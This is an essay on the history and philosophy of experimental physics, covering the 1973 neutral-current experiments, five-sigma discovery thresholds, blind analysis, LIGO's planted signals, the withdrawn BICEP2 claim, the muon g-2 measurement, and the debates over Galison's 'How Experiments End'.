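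Some high-energy hadrons passed through the thinner plate and left tracks in the chamber behind it. The team took these tracks for muons and counted neutral-current events as charged-current ones. This was the opposite of the error with the old detector, which had missed muons and so led the team to count charged-current events as neutral-current ones. Cline first estimated that hadrons very likely came through in less than 20 percent of events, and in October the team used 13 percent. The true proportion was more than twice the October figure.

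A simplified calculation shows how the same photographs could give very different corrected ratios, depending on how often hadrons came through the plate and were counted as muons. In November the team found a raw ratio of muonless events to events with muons of 0.18, and thought it was detecting about 85 percent of the muons. In 1,000 events, that ratio means about 153 had no detected muon. If no hadrons come through, lost muons account for all but about 3 of these, and the corrected ratio is 0.003. If hadrons come through 13 percent of the time, the 153 are what remains of about 175 events that would otherwise have looked muonless. About 30 of the 175 are neutral-current events, and the ratio is 0.03. At 30 percent, the 153 are what remains of about 218, about 80 of which are neutral-current events, and the ratio is 0.09.

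The team did not see this for about two months, and Galison gives several reasons. Hadrons had not been a problem with the thick iron, nobody had measured what came out of neutrino collisions at these energies, the team was under great pressure to give an answer, and the Wisconsin members were finding what they had expected to find. The last reason resembles what happened to Einstein and de Haas in 1915, except that here the expectation came from the experimenters' own earlier measurements and went against the theory that was coming into favour.

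Attempts to check the result sometimes made it worse. William Ford and Mann wanted to avoid losing muons, so they concentrated on events at the back of the front section, next to the muon detector, where few muons could miss it. They got 0.057 ± 0.053. But these events also had the least material between them and the plate, so their hadrons were the most likely to come through, which was the other background.

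Cline wrote on 11 October that the data were inconsistent with CERN's unless this was the one experiment in a hundred that goes wrong by chance "or something else is wrong". By mid-November he and Mann were convinced they had no evidence for neutral currents, and Rubbia agreed. Mann drafted a paper reporting a ratio of 0.05 ± 0.05, to replace the one still waiting at the journal. The leaders also signed a letter to Lagarrigue. Robert Wilson, the director of Fermilab, advised them to wait, and they never sent it, but Rubbia took an unsigned copy to CERN.

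| When | Detector | Ratio of neutral-current to charged-current events |
|---|---|---|
| August 1973 | Original | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
| September 1973 | Original, more data | 0.29 ± 0.09 |
| 11 October 1973 | Rebuilt | Below 0.07 (90 percent confidence) |
| Mid-November 1973 | Rebuilt | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| 6 December 1973 | Rebuilt | Between 0.05 and 0.15 |
| Late December 1973 | Rebuilt, new hadron correction | 0.12 to 0.15 |
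| 1974 | Published | 0.11 ± 0.05 (neutrinos), 0.32 ± 0.09 (antineutrinos) |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the team changed the mixture of neutrinos and antineutrinos in the beam as well as the detector.

### A beam of known particles

The news alarmed people at CERN. Willibald Jentschke, the director general, called the Gargamelle group to a meeting and cross-examined them. One senior physicist there bet half his wine cellar against the result and lost. When Jentschke told Perkins in a lift that people were saying the result could be wrong, Perkins replied that 85 percent of his previous experiments had been wrong.

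Critics focused on the neutron cascades, which they thought Fry and Haidt had treated too optimistically. So in November and December 1973 CERN sent single protons of known momentum, at four settings from 4 to 19 GeV, into Gargamelle. A fast proton starts the same kind of cascade as a fast neutron, but it leaves a track, so the physicists knew where each cascade began and with what energy. The team chose its questions in advance, ran the background program with a proton as the starting particle, and recorded the predictions. It then measured how far each proton went before its first visible collision, and how far the cascade went before its last collision above 1 GeV. Both distances agreed well with the predictions at every momentum.

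This check seems to me the hardest to argue with in this episode. The earlier arguments had shown that neutrons could not explain the events if the program was right, and this check tested the program on cascades whose origin was known. The test was incomplete because the protons went through freon, while the neutrons in question had come through iron and copper. But the dispute was about how cascades spread, and the critics had no reply on that point. Haidt presented the analysis in April 1974.

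### "I don't see how to make these effects go away"

At Fermilab, Richard Imlay, Bernard Aubert, T. Y. Ling and Sulak worked almost full time on the hadrons, and their estimates of how many came through the steel kept rising. On 6 December Cline reported in a talk that the corrected ratio lay between 0.05 and 0.15, and he concluded that it was very likely too small for Weinberg's theory. On 13 December he circulated a memorandum in which he put the signal at around 10 percent and wrote, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away."

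The number had hardly changed between the talk and the memorandum. On 6 December Cline was asking whether the signal was as big as Weinberg's theory required, and a week later he was asking whether it could be zero. He gave three reasons for thinking it was not zero. A Monte Carlo calculation now gave 0.1, and the events were spread through the detector as neutrino events should be. The third reason, which Galison thinks weighed most with him, was that five of twenty candidates, all in the middle of the detector, had no hint of a wide-angle track. A muon from one of these would have had to come out well separated from the hadrons, where the spark chambers could hardly have missed it. This argument did not depend on computer simulations, which Cline had never quite trusted.

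Five days later Aubert, Ling and Imlay finished a detailed study of the hadrons, and the ratio rose to between 0.12 and 0.15. In January Mann went through the photographs again with stricter rules, rechecked for muons, and judged 8 of 13 candidates "good to look at". The team then decided to publish the original paper with a note that further work had confirmed it, and sent off a second paper in March. Physicists joked that the team had discovered "alternating neutral currents".

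E1A recovered partly because its members had to explain away an earlier positive result of their own and a published one from CERN. If the rebuilt detector had been the first, its ratio of 0.05 ± 0.05 would have agreed with everything Cline and Mann had measured before, and they would have had much less reason to ask how many hadrons were getting through the steel.

Groups using other detectors at Fermilab, Argonne and Brookhaven also reported neutral currents at a conference in London in June 1974. By then, the evidence that the effect existed was stronger than the evidence for its size. The Gargamelle ratios implied a value of 0.38 ± 0.09 for the one unknown constant in Weinberg's theory, which physicists now put at about 0.23. According to the CERN Courier, E1A's pair of ratios did not fit the theory for any value of the constant.

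## Written stopping rules, and the BICEP2 claim that had to be withdrawn

When referees held up the Fermilab paper in 1973, part of the dispute was about how many standard deviations the team could claim. By convention, particle physicists now claim a "discovery" only at five standard deviations, or "five sigma" (σ is the symbol for standard deviation). They also hide some results from the people analysing them, and test some searches by secretly planting false signals in the data. These practices take some, but not all, of the decision to stop away from experimenters who want an answer. In 2014 the BICEP2 team, using a telescope at the South Pole, passed the five-sigma threshold but had to withdraw its claim within a year.

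### Five sigma

If a detector is expected to record 10,000 background events, the actual number will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 100, the square root of the expected number. An excess of 500 events is therefore five sigma. Background alone would produce an excess at least that large with a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, about one in 3.5 million.

*On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (Chekanov and Weik, 2026) describes this figure as the probability that the observed signal arises from a fluctuation of the known background. Many physicists put it that way, but it isn't quite right. The figure is how often background alone would produce such a signal, not how likely it is that a given signal came from background. If a particle does not exist, every five-sigma excess in a search for it is a false signal, however rare such excesses are.

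*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-sigma threshold to searches for new particles in the 1960s. Physicists plotted the combined mass of groups of particles and looked for a bump where an unknown particle had decayed. They did not know where the bump would be, so a chance bump anywhere could fool them. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) puts the number of potential bumps at 100,000 a year. At three sigma, background would have produced about 135 false bumps a year, and at five sigma about one every 35 years. One physicist who worked through such numbers advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects" and experimenters to treat anything smaller as a reason to repeat the experiment.

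Searching in many places raises the chance of finding a misleading excess, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. If a plot has 100 bins and each has a 1 percent chance of a misleading excess, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Physicists now calculate a correction for this in each search. In 2012 ATLAS, one of the two detectors that found the Higgs boson at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, recorded an excess of 5.9 sigma at one particular mass. Background alone was about 100 times more likely to produce an excess that large somewhere between 110 and 600 GeV than at that one mass, so the correction reduced the significance to 5.1 sigma.

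The correction covers one search. Chekanov and Weik point out that it is hard to determine how many plots physicists have examined across all of the collider's papers, so nobody can fully correct for them. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives a recent example. ATLAS and the other large detector, CMS, both recorded a bump near 750 GeV, at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma. It went away when they took more data, so even agreement between two detectors had not been enough to show that the bump was real.

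A five-sigma threshold protects much less against systematic error. The standard deviation of 100 in the example measures only random variation. Suppose the physicists are also unsure how well their detector rejects background, so the expected 10,000 could be off by 300. The combined uncertainty is √(100² + 300²), or 316, and the excess of 500 is only 1.6 sigma. More data barely helps. With a hundred times as many events, the excess is 50,000, the random error 1,000 and the systematic error 30,000, which gives 1.7 sigma, or 50 sigma if the systematic error is left out.

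*Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives protection against such mistakes as one reason for a high threshold, since physicists who underestimate their systematic errors may have a σ that is several times too small. It also argues that, after a reasonable look-elsewhere correction, chance stops being the main worry at around three sigma. Beyond that, physicists have to decide whether they have found new physics or a systematic error, and more sigmas do not help them choose. I think physicists' talk of five sigma tends to hide this.

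Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, called the blanket five-sigma rule "far too blunt a tool" and suggested different thresholds for different kinds of search. He also considered dropping the threshold and quoting only the probabilities, but suspected that physicists would want to keep a fixed line between discovery and failure. In practice they already relax the rule, often accepting three sigma as "evidence" for effects that theory firmly predicts, such as Higgs bosons sometimes appearing in pairs.

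### Hidden answers and planted signals

Blind analysis is meant to prevent what Einstein and de Haas did, which was to stop checking when their result came close to 1. The analysts settle every correction, and every rule for discarding data, before they see the result. One way to hide the result is to have someone else alter it by a secret amount. If a colleague had multiplied all of Einstein and de Haas's values of *g* by 1.36 without telling them the factor, they would have seen 1.90 the first time and 1.39 the second. Neither number would have looked right or wrong, so they would have had to choose between the measurements by how well they had made them. They could still have borrowed a wrong value for the magnetisation of their iron, because blind analysis removes only the influence of an expected answer.

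The physicists at LIGO, a pair of American observatories, and their European partners at Virgo were searching for gravitational waves, ripples in space that move an observatory's mirrors very slightly. Nobody had yet detected one directly, so they didn't know whether their searches would recognise one. The collaborations therefore agreed that a few people would sometimes move the mirrors to imitate a passing wave, without telling the analysts when. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012) describes this as a test of both the analysis software and the procedure for validating an event.

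In the first attempt, described in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), a planted signal coincided with strong ground vibrations at the Livingston observatory. The analysts had a rule for throwing out such periods, so the signal never reached their final list. They learned the details of the injections before they had searched the discarded periods for strong candidates, so they could not test that step blind.

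In 2010 the collaborations tried again. The analysts found what looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other, and called it the "Big Dog" because the likely directions included the constellation Canis Major. According to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), the signal was strong enough to convince nearly everyone fairly quickly that it was either real or planted. They could not tell which until the "opening of the envelope", and meanwhile put extreme effort into analysing the event and writing it up. The signal was planted, and some of its puzzling features came from slightly out-of-date software that the injection team had used. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that, without the Big Dog, the run contained no gravitational waves above the noise. Collins, the sociologist who reviewed Galison's book, had spent years among LIGO's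 scientists and wrote a book about the exercise.

The Big Dog showed that the analysts could find a signal of that kind and would check it thoroughly. It could not show how they would handle a background that nobody had thought of, because the injection team had imitated a gravitational wave. Planted signals can also become a background. Physicists who searched LIGO's old data again with newer software found a highly significant signal that at first looked like two neutron stars merging. The full title of *GW070605* (2026) identifies it as an undisclosed injection.

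### A swirl in the oldest light

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded almost exponentially for a tiny fraction of a second at its beginning. Such an expansion should have produced gravitational waves, which should have left a swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the radiation's polarisation, the direction in which its waves vibrate. Variations in density in the early universe could not have made that pattern. Physicists express the strength of the gravitational waves as *r*, the ratio of their effect to that of the density variations. Predictions of *r* covered a very wide range, so the experimenters had no expected number at which to stop. They did expect the signal to have a particular shape, with the swirls strongest over patches of sky about two degrees across.

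BICEP2 was a small telescope at the South Pole, with a 26-centimetre aperture and 512 detectors. It observed one patch covering about 1 percent of the sky for some 590 days between 2010 and 2012. The known source of B-modes was gravitational lensing, in which matter along the way bends the light and distorts its ordinary polarisation. In *BICEP2 I*, Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014) simulated 500 skies with lensing and instrument noise but no gravitational waves, and found that the real sky had far more B-mode power at large scales. By extrapolating from the spread of the simulations, the team estimated that chance would produce such an excess about once in eight million tries. The shape of the excess fitted gravitational waves with an *r* of 0.20.

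The team then looked for faults in the telescope. It split the data in half in 14 ways, for example into the first and second halves of the observing period, and subtracted one half's map from the other's. A pattern on the sky cancels in the subtraction, but a fault that affects only one half does not. The data passed every test. The excess also appeared when the team compared its map with one from BICEP1, an earlier telescope with different detectors.

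These were good tests, and later work has not overturned them, but they could not have detected dust in our galaxy. The dust is on the sky, so its pattern is the same in both halves of the data and in both telescopes' maps.

### How the team estimated the dust

Dust grains between the stars line up with the galaxy's magnetic field and give off polarised microwaves, partly as B-modes. The BICEP2 team knew this and had picked a patch of sky that seemed to have little dust. Nobody had published a map of the polarised dust there, so the team used models. One started from a map of total dust emission at 353 gigahertz (GHz), made by the European satellite Planck, scaled it down to 150 GHz, and assumed that 5 percent of it was polarised everywhere. Another took the polarised fraction from images that Planck scientists had shown in conference talks. All the models predicted much less B-mode power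 than the team had found.

The power of the dust signal varies as the square of its polarised fraction, so if the dust in the patch were about 13 percent polarised instead of 5, its power would be more than six times as high and would account for the whole excess. The team acknowledged this possibility in the journal version of its paper, and that no public data ruled it out.

A second observing frequency could have separated the two explanations. Dust gets brighter relative to the background radiation at higher frequencies, but BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz. The team could only compare its map with BICEP1's much noisier map at 100 GHz. The significance figures in the paper therefore measure the evidence against quite different explanations.

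| Figure | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
| 5.2σ | Lensing and instrument noise alone |
| 7.0σ | No gravitational waves, assuming no dust |
| 5.9σ | No gravitational waves, assuming as much dust as the model the team thought most likely |
| 2.2σ, later 1.7σ | Dust instead of gravitational waves, however much dust there is |

BICEP2's claim about the early universe depended on its weakest evidence, the comparison with 100 GHz data. The evidence against dust from that comparison fell to 1.7σ after outside physicists pointed out that the team had included lensing in its calculation. The team also simulated 500 skies in which dust caused the excess, and in 45 of them (9%) the evidence against dust was stronger than in the real data.

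The first version of the paper nevertheless ended by announcing that "the long search for tensor B-modes is apparently over", meaning B-modes from gravitational waves. The BICEP2 team had listed dust as a possible background and tested for it, but had never measured how much dust emission there was in its patch of sky. The Gargamelle group had measured its neutron background in the same photographs as its signal. The BICEP2 signal's significance against lensing and noise, however high, could not rule out dust.

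### Planck's measurement

In May 2014, Mortonson and Seljak's *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* reanalysed the data without fixing the strength of the dust in advance. The fit favoured no gravitational waves and put *r* below 0.11. In the journal version of its paper, the BICEP2 team dropped the dust model based on conference talks because its uncertainty was "unquantifiable". The team also added a note that new Planck papers suggested there might well be more dust than any of its models assumed.

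In September the Planck scientists published measurements of polarised dust away from the plane of the galaxy, including the area around BICEP2's patch. *Constraint on the primordial gravitational waves* (2014) gives their estimate of the dust power at 150 GHz as 0.0132 μK² (millionths of a degree, squared), roughly the size of BICEP2's signal. The estimate had a statistical uncertainty of about 20 percent and a separate uncertainty of about 20 percent from extrapolating from 353 GHz. Dust could therefore explain the whole signal, but some of the signal could still have come from gravitational waves.

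The two teams then combined their data. BICEP2 and its successor, the Keck Array, had a map about 20 times more sensitive than Planck's at a similar frequency, while Planck had the 353 GHz map, where dust dominates. In units that make the background radiation equally bright at both frequencies, dust is about 25 times brighter at 353 GHz than at 150 GHz. Let *c* be the power from the early universe and *d* the power from dust at 150 GHz. The power in the 150 GHz map, the power that the two maps share, and the power in the 353 GHz map should be

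*c* + *d*, *c* + 25*d* and *c* + 625*d*.

The shared power would equal the power at 150 GHz if gravitational waves caused the whole excess, and would be 25 times greater if dust did. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) found that the shared power was much greater, as expected from dust. The fit gave strong evidence for dust, no significant evidence for gravitational waves, and an *r* below 0.12 with 95 percent confidence. It also detected lensing at 7.0 sigma.

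So the claim was withdrawn, but the excess over lensing and noise remained highly significant in the combined data. Later in 2015 the Keck Array added observations at 95 GHz, and *BICEP2 / Keck Array VI* (2015) lowered the upper limit on *r* to 0.09. That limit still allows weaker gravitational waves from inflation.

### A precision goal and a moving prediction

In 2025, physicists at Fermilab ended an experiment to measure the *g* of the muon, which is slightly larger than 2 because of particles that quantum theory allows to appear briefly around the muon. If those include an unknown kind of particle, *g* should differ slightly from the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found such a difference. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), the Fermilab team's first result, agreed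 with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction. The team reported half the amount by which *g* exceeds 2, and the gap was about 2 parts per million of that quantity.

The muons circulated in a magnetic ring, and their spins turned slightly faster than their direction of travel. As the muons decayed they emitted positrons, whose number rose and fell at a frequency equal to the difference between the two rates. The team measured this frequency with a clock whose exact rate it did not know. *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024) credits Greg Bock and Joe Lykken of Fermilab with setting and monitoring this blinding clock. The hidden change in its rate could conceal a gap of 2 parts per million, so the analysts could not steer their result towards Brookhaven's value or the theory.

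This experiment also had a stopping criterion that did not depend on the result, an uncertainty of 0.14 parts per million. The 2024 report, based on three years of data, had reached 0.20, and most of that was still random error. More data could therefore reduce the uncertainty, whereas it could not have solved BICEP2's problem with dust. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) reached 0.127 with the full data in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, and the team published a final report in 2026.

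By then theorists had raised the prediction by about 1.9 parts per million. The change came from its most uncertain part, the contribution of particles that feel the strong force. In 2020 the international group that compiles the prediction took this part from measurements of collisions between electrons and positrons. In 2025 the group took it from large computer simulations of the strong force instead, partly because a newer collision experiment had disagreed with the older ones. The remaining gap between prediction and measurement was about 0.3 parts per million, well within the prediction's uncertainty of about 0.5.

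The measurement is now about four times more precise than the prediction, so the experimenters had good reason to stop. Finding out whether an unknown particle affects the muon depends on the theorists, who have yet to explain why the collision experiments disagree.

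## Why the experiments ended: Galison's account and its critics

The muon team at Fermilab could stop in 2025 because it had reached the precision it had chosen in advance. The experimenters in Galison's three episodes had no such target and had to judge when they had excluded enough alternatives. In the last two chapters of *How Experiments End*, Galison argues more generally that evidence persuades experimenters as it becomes more direct and more stable, and that their existing commitments to theories and types of instrument limit which alternatives they think to check.

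### Directness and stability

An experiment becomes more direct as the experimenters remove or measure its backgrounds, and more stable as the result survives changes of apparatus, conditions and analysis. A muonless photograph that the Gargamelle group took in 1971 was more direct evidence by 1973, because the physicists could then estimate that neutrons accounted for only about one candidate in ten. At Fermilab, the Harvard physicists' result became more stable when they counted events in larger and smaller regions of their detector and the proportion of muonless events stayed roughly constant, although the result did not at first survive the rebuilding of the detector.

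Galison calls this slow process "reinforcement" and finds no single moment of discovery in either neutral-current experiment. Each study of a background took weeks or months and convinced a few more members of the group. The evidence also changed before publication. Cline's memorandum of December 1973 relied partly on five photographs with no trace of a wide-angle muon. The paper his team submitted the following March used nine graphs, which showed, for example, how often hadrons got through the steel. Graphs were a reasonable choice, since few readers knew the spark chambers well enough to judge the photographs, but as a result the paper does not explain why Cline changed his mind.

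Galison attributes differences like the one between Anderson and Street to two traditions, one of pictures and one of counters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a criticism by the philosopher Kent Staley, who thinks the two traditions are more alike than Galison claims, because even a claim based on one golden event rests on a statistical argument. The single electron at Aachen suggests that both are partly right, since the published case for it was statistical but the picture alone had convinced Perkins.

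### Commitments to theories and to instruments

Galison sorts experimenters' commitments into long-, medium- and short-term ones, borrowing the historian Fernand Braudel's idea that history moves at several speeds at once. In Franklin's summary, the neutral-current experimenters had a long-term commitment to unifying the weak and electromagnetic forces, a medium-term commitment to gauge theories, which derive forces from symmetries, and a short-term commitment to Weinberg and Salam's theory. An experimenter may also be committed to a type of instrument, such as the bubble chamber, for a whole career, to a specific device, such as Gargamelle, for some years, and to a particular run for a few months.

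The gyromagnetic experiments fit this scheme well. The long-term commitment was to Ampère's idea that magnetism comes from moving charge, and the short-term one was to a simple picture of electrons in orbit, which implied *g* = 1. When Stewart, Beck and Barnett tried to explain a value near 2, each gave up that simple picture and kept Ampère's idea.

Experimenters' commitments narrow their search before they take any data. Hacking singles out Galison's point that experimenters build theoretical assumptions into their apparatus. For example, the physicists who first designed the Fermilab detector assumed that every interesting event contained a muon. Short-term constraints include the rules for choosing which data to analyse. Physicists learn these rules on the job, as the Gargamelle group did when it argued over photographs around a table.

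Galison thinks experiments can continue while theories change because commitments at different levels seldom fail together. Physicists measured the gyromagnetic ratio under classical electromagnetism, Bohr's early quantum theory and the quantum mechanics of the 1920s without having to replace their magnetometers each time. Hacking adds that this freedom shrinks as instruments grow. A physicist can alter any part of a tabletop device, whereas an accelerator laboratory has largely fixed in advance what kind of data it can produce.

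The scheme is better at describing commitments than at predicting how long they will last. In 1972 nobody could have known whether Weinberg and Salam's theory would be a short-term commitment or last for fifty years.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | Main background | How the experimenters measured it | What triggered the stop | What later changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyromagnetic ratio, 1915 | The earth's magnetic field, pulling on the iron | Cancelled it with coils and checked that the swing no longer depended on the fibre's angle, but took the iron's magnetisation from standard curves | A value of 1.02, against a prediction of 1 | Better measurements gave values near 2 |
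| Muon, 1937 | Electrons | Measured how much energy shower particles lost in lead and platinum | Single particles lost far less energy than electrons of the same momentum | In 1947 physicists found that it was not Yukawa's particle |
| Neutral currents at CERN, 1973 | Neutrons from the surrounding metal | Counted neutrons born inside the chamber and simulated the rest | The simulation was ready and a rival seemed close behind | A test with protons supported the simulation |
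| BICEP2, 2014 | Polarised dust in our galaxy | Estimated it from models | An excess of over five sigma that passed every test of the telescope | Planck measured the dust, and the claim fell |

In the two cases where the result held up, the experimenters had measured the main background in their own apparatus, using particles they could identify independently. Anderson and Neddermeyer used electrons from showers, and the Gargamelle group used neutrons whose origin was visible in the photograph. The other two results did not hold up, and in both cases the experimenters had taken a decisive number from elsewhere, the magnetisation of iron in 1915 and the polarisation of dust in 2014. Four cases can't establish a rule, and the Gargamelle group also borrowed numbers. Its program used earlier measurements of how much energy protons keep in a collision. But the group then tested the program on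 protons, whereas nobody had yet tested the models of the dust in BICEP2's patch of sky.

The philosopher Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, blames the BICEP2 failure on rushed data analysis. That may be true of how the team treated the dust, but it seems unfair to the rest of the analysis, which later work has not overturned. More time spent on the same data also would not have revealed the dust.

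The neutral-current experiments also used theory differently from the 1915 experiment, in which Einstein and de Haas stopped at a value supplied by the theory they were testing. Weinberg and Salam's theory persuaded physicists that a search at the 20 percent level was worthwhile. But physicists calculated the backgrounds, as Galison observes, mostly from established physics, so the theory under test did not supply the number of neutrons to subtract.

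### Two methods that agreed on a wrong value

The value *g* = 1 is awkward for Galison's account because it appears to have had both of the virtues he describes. Einstein and de Haas had dealt with every disturbance on their list, and de Haas's rebuilt apparatus and Barnett's reverse experiment then both seemed to support the theory.

This kind of agreement ought to be convincing. Franklin (1993), in *Experimental Questions*, follows Hacking in arguing that different instruments have different backgrounds and systematic errors, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if their errors produced the same wrong answer. The instruments of 1915 and 1917 were different. Einstein and de Haas probably went wrong partly because of the magnetisation value they borrowed, and Barnett because of eddy currents in his magnetometer.

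By 1917 Barnett had taken Einstein's number as his standard, so the experimenters were no longer independent. Two laboratories with unrelated errors can still agree if both stop looking for errors once their results match the same number.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the rule for stopping matters. Suppose that *g* is really 2, and that each version of a laboratory's apparatus has a one in ten chance of giving a value near 1 because of an undetected error. If two laboratories each build one version and report whatever it gives, the chance that both report a value near 1 is one in a hundred. Now suppose that each laboratory keeps rebuilding until it gets a value near 1, and gives up after five versions. The chance that a laboratory reports a value near 1 is now 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, and the chance that both do is 0.41², or about one in six. This increase happens even if the apparatus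 is just as reliable as before and the laboratories never communicate.

The agreement was also looser than Barnett made it sound, since his 1917 values ran as high as 1.4. Across all the results, including the 1.4 that Einstein and de Haas set aside and Barnett's 2.3, the measured value changed whenever someone changed the apparatus, so it was not stable by Galison's own standard. The existence of the effect was stable, since magnetised iron turned in every version of the experiment and turning iron became magnetised, but that stability can easily be mistaken for evidence of the effect's size.

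Independence returned when experimenters got results they did not want. Beck and Arvidsson both expected 1 and found values near 2. Einstein also became more careful. According to the Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 12*, he doubted that the new gyromagnetic measurements the Hamburg physicist Johannes Classen wrote to him about in 1921 were conclusive, and advised "great caution". Franklin finds the episode reassuring because the measurement mattered enough for physicists to repeat it until they agreed on a value that contradicted the theory. That is fair, but physicists have little reason to repeat less important measurements, so wrong values for those could survive much longer.

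### Why believe a direct and stable result?

Franklin's one substantial criticism of the book is that Galison does not explain why directness and stability are good reasons to believe a result. Franklin agrees that they are and has spent much of his career studying why. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists his strategies for justifying belief in a result, along with two of Hacking's.

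| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Intervene and look for the predicted change (Hacking) | Inject fluid into a cell under a microscope |
| Confirm the result with different apparatus (Hacking) | See the same dots in a cell with several types of microscope |
| Check that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena | Try a new spectrometer on the known lines of hydrogen |
| Check that it shows artefacts that ought to be there | Find the spectrum of the oil in which a sample is dissolved |
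| Eliminate plausible errors and rival explanations | Rule out lightning and dust at Saturn |
| Argue from the results themselves | Galileo's spots of light beside Jupiter went through eclipses, as moons would |
| Explain the result by a theory with independent support | The W particle, a carrier of the weak force, had a predicted mass of 82 GeV, and two experiments found 81 and 80 |
| Use apparatus based on a well-supported theory | Electron microscopes |
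| Use statistics | Require a bump to stand several standard deviations above background |

The strategies share a logic, which a rule of probability makes explicit. The odds that a result is real, after some piece of evidence, are

odds before × (chance of the evidence if the result is real) / (chance of the evidence if it is an artefact).

Measuring a background lowers the bottom figure because it leaves less for an artefact to explain. Changing the apparatus lowers it because an artefact would probably change too. In the made-up example, both laboratories are sure to report 1 if it is correct. Their agreement on 1 would then multiply the odds in favour of 1 by about 100 if each reported its first value, but by only about 6 if each stopped when it got near 1.

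The rule also shows that repeating a result with changed apparatus doesn't help to exclude a background that the change would leave untouched. The result would be as likely to persist if it were an artefact as if it were real. This is why BICEP2's 14 ways of splitting its data did not protect against dust. Boyd mentions DAMA/LIBRA, which has reported a dark matter signal for decades, but no other experiment has corroborated it. Another ten years of the same signal from the same detector would make chance a less likely explanation, but the main worry has always been a background that the detector would keep recording.

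Agreement with theory is on Franklin's list, although it misled Einstein and de Haas. It was a good argument for the W because the theory that predicted it already had other experimental support, and the events matched that theory in several respects, including the mass, the high sideways momentum of the electrons and the absence of jets of other particles. In 1915 the orbital theory gave Einstein and de Haas only one number to check, and no other experiment had tested the theory in iron.

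### Is persuasion social?

Andrew Pickering, whose own history of neutral currents emphasised the interests of physicists, reviewed Galison's book in 1988. He liked its picture of an argument as a package of skills, instruments, models and theories that support one another, but thought the book took two conflicting approaches. In his view, Galison writes as a historian when he shows that particular arguments persuade particular people in particular settings, which suggests a sociological account of knowledge. But he also writes as a physicist, presenting the last argument in each controversy as unanswerable and treating the earlier ones with irony. As an example of the second approach, Pickering cites Galison's list, drawn up "with hindsight", of what Millikan and Cameron got wrong.

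The complaint has some force, because what physicists learned later cannot explain what persuaded Millikan in 1928. But the useful criticism of Millikan is that other sets of exponentials would also have fitted his readings, and that doesn't depend on hindsight.

Pickering argues that physicists accepted neutral currents because they "could see how to ply their trade more profitably" if the currents were real. Franklin quotes Galison's three replies. The first is that it is unfair to demand that experiments prove their conclusions by logic alone and then, when they do not, to attribute physicists' beliefs entirely to their interests. The second is that theories are less flexible than Pickering's view requires, because mathematics and known facts rule out most adjustments. The third is that experimenters' skills and techniques constrain what they can conclude.

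Franklin adds the example of Cline, who had spent years showing that certain neutral currents were absent and then accepted that others existed. Pickering could answer that his claim is about the profession, whose interests may differ from one man's. E1A's behaviour in November 1973 is harder for him to explain. Theorists were pressing for an answer and many hoped for neutral currents, yet the team drafted a paper denying that they existed. Pickering might reply that the team reversed its position within weeks. Pressure from theorists and from CERN probably does explain why the team kept checking, but not why more hadrons turned out to be getting through the steel than it had allowed for.

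Pickering and Franklin disagree about the same question in a later case. In 1976 and 1977 groups at Oxford and the University of Washington looked in atoms for a slight difference between left and right that Weinberg and Salam's theory predicted, and did not find it. In 1978 and 1979 a group at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center found the predicted difference with a beam of electrons, and physicists accepted the theory. Pickering holds that they chose to believe the Stanford result, even though the atomic experiments were no weaker than before. Franklin replies that the two results never had equal weight. The atomic experiments used untried apparatus, had systematic uncertainties as large as the effect, and gave some inconsistent results, while the Stanford group had checked its errors very carefully. He also notes that later atomic experiments agreed with the theory, but Pickering objects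 to that kind of hindsight. The size of the uncertainties is a better argument because physicists knew about them in 1979.

Bloor objects more narrowly that Galison accuses sociologists of leaving nature out, yet his own account of results that "stand up in court" looks much like theirs, because a court is a social institution. Bloor also shows that Galison misread the sociologist Barry Barnes, who denied that scientists learn merely by contemplating nature but did not deny that nature matters. The remaining disagreement is smaller than the polemics suggest. Even Pickering later wrote that the outcomes of experiments depend on how the world is.

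### The experimenters' regress

Collins raises a more fundamental objection, which he calls the experimenters' regress. A correct result is one that a properly working apparatus produces, but often the only way to tell whether a new apparatus works properly is to see whether it gives correct results. If nobody yet knows the correct result, the reasoning is circular. Collins thinks evidence alone cannot break the circle, and that scientists break it by negotiation, in which careers and interests play a part.

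Collins's main example is Joseph Weber, an American physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none. Collins argues that they were not true copies of Weber's experiment, and that nobody could calibrate such a detector independently because nobody had a known gravitational wave to test it with. Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Weber's critics exchanged data and programs, analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method and still saw nothing. They also sent acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, while Weber's method failed to find such pulses. Weber had made a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences in data that the detectors had recorded four hours apart.

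Collins is right that an acoustic pulse isn't a gravitational wave. But to defend Weber's result on that basis, one would have to explain why his method missed the pulses and detected the waves, while six other groups' methods detected the pulses and missed the waves. One could invent such an explanation, but its only support was the wish to keep the result.

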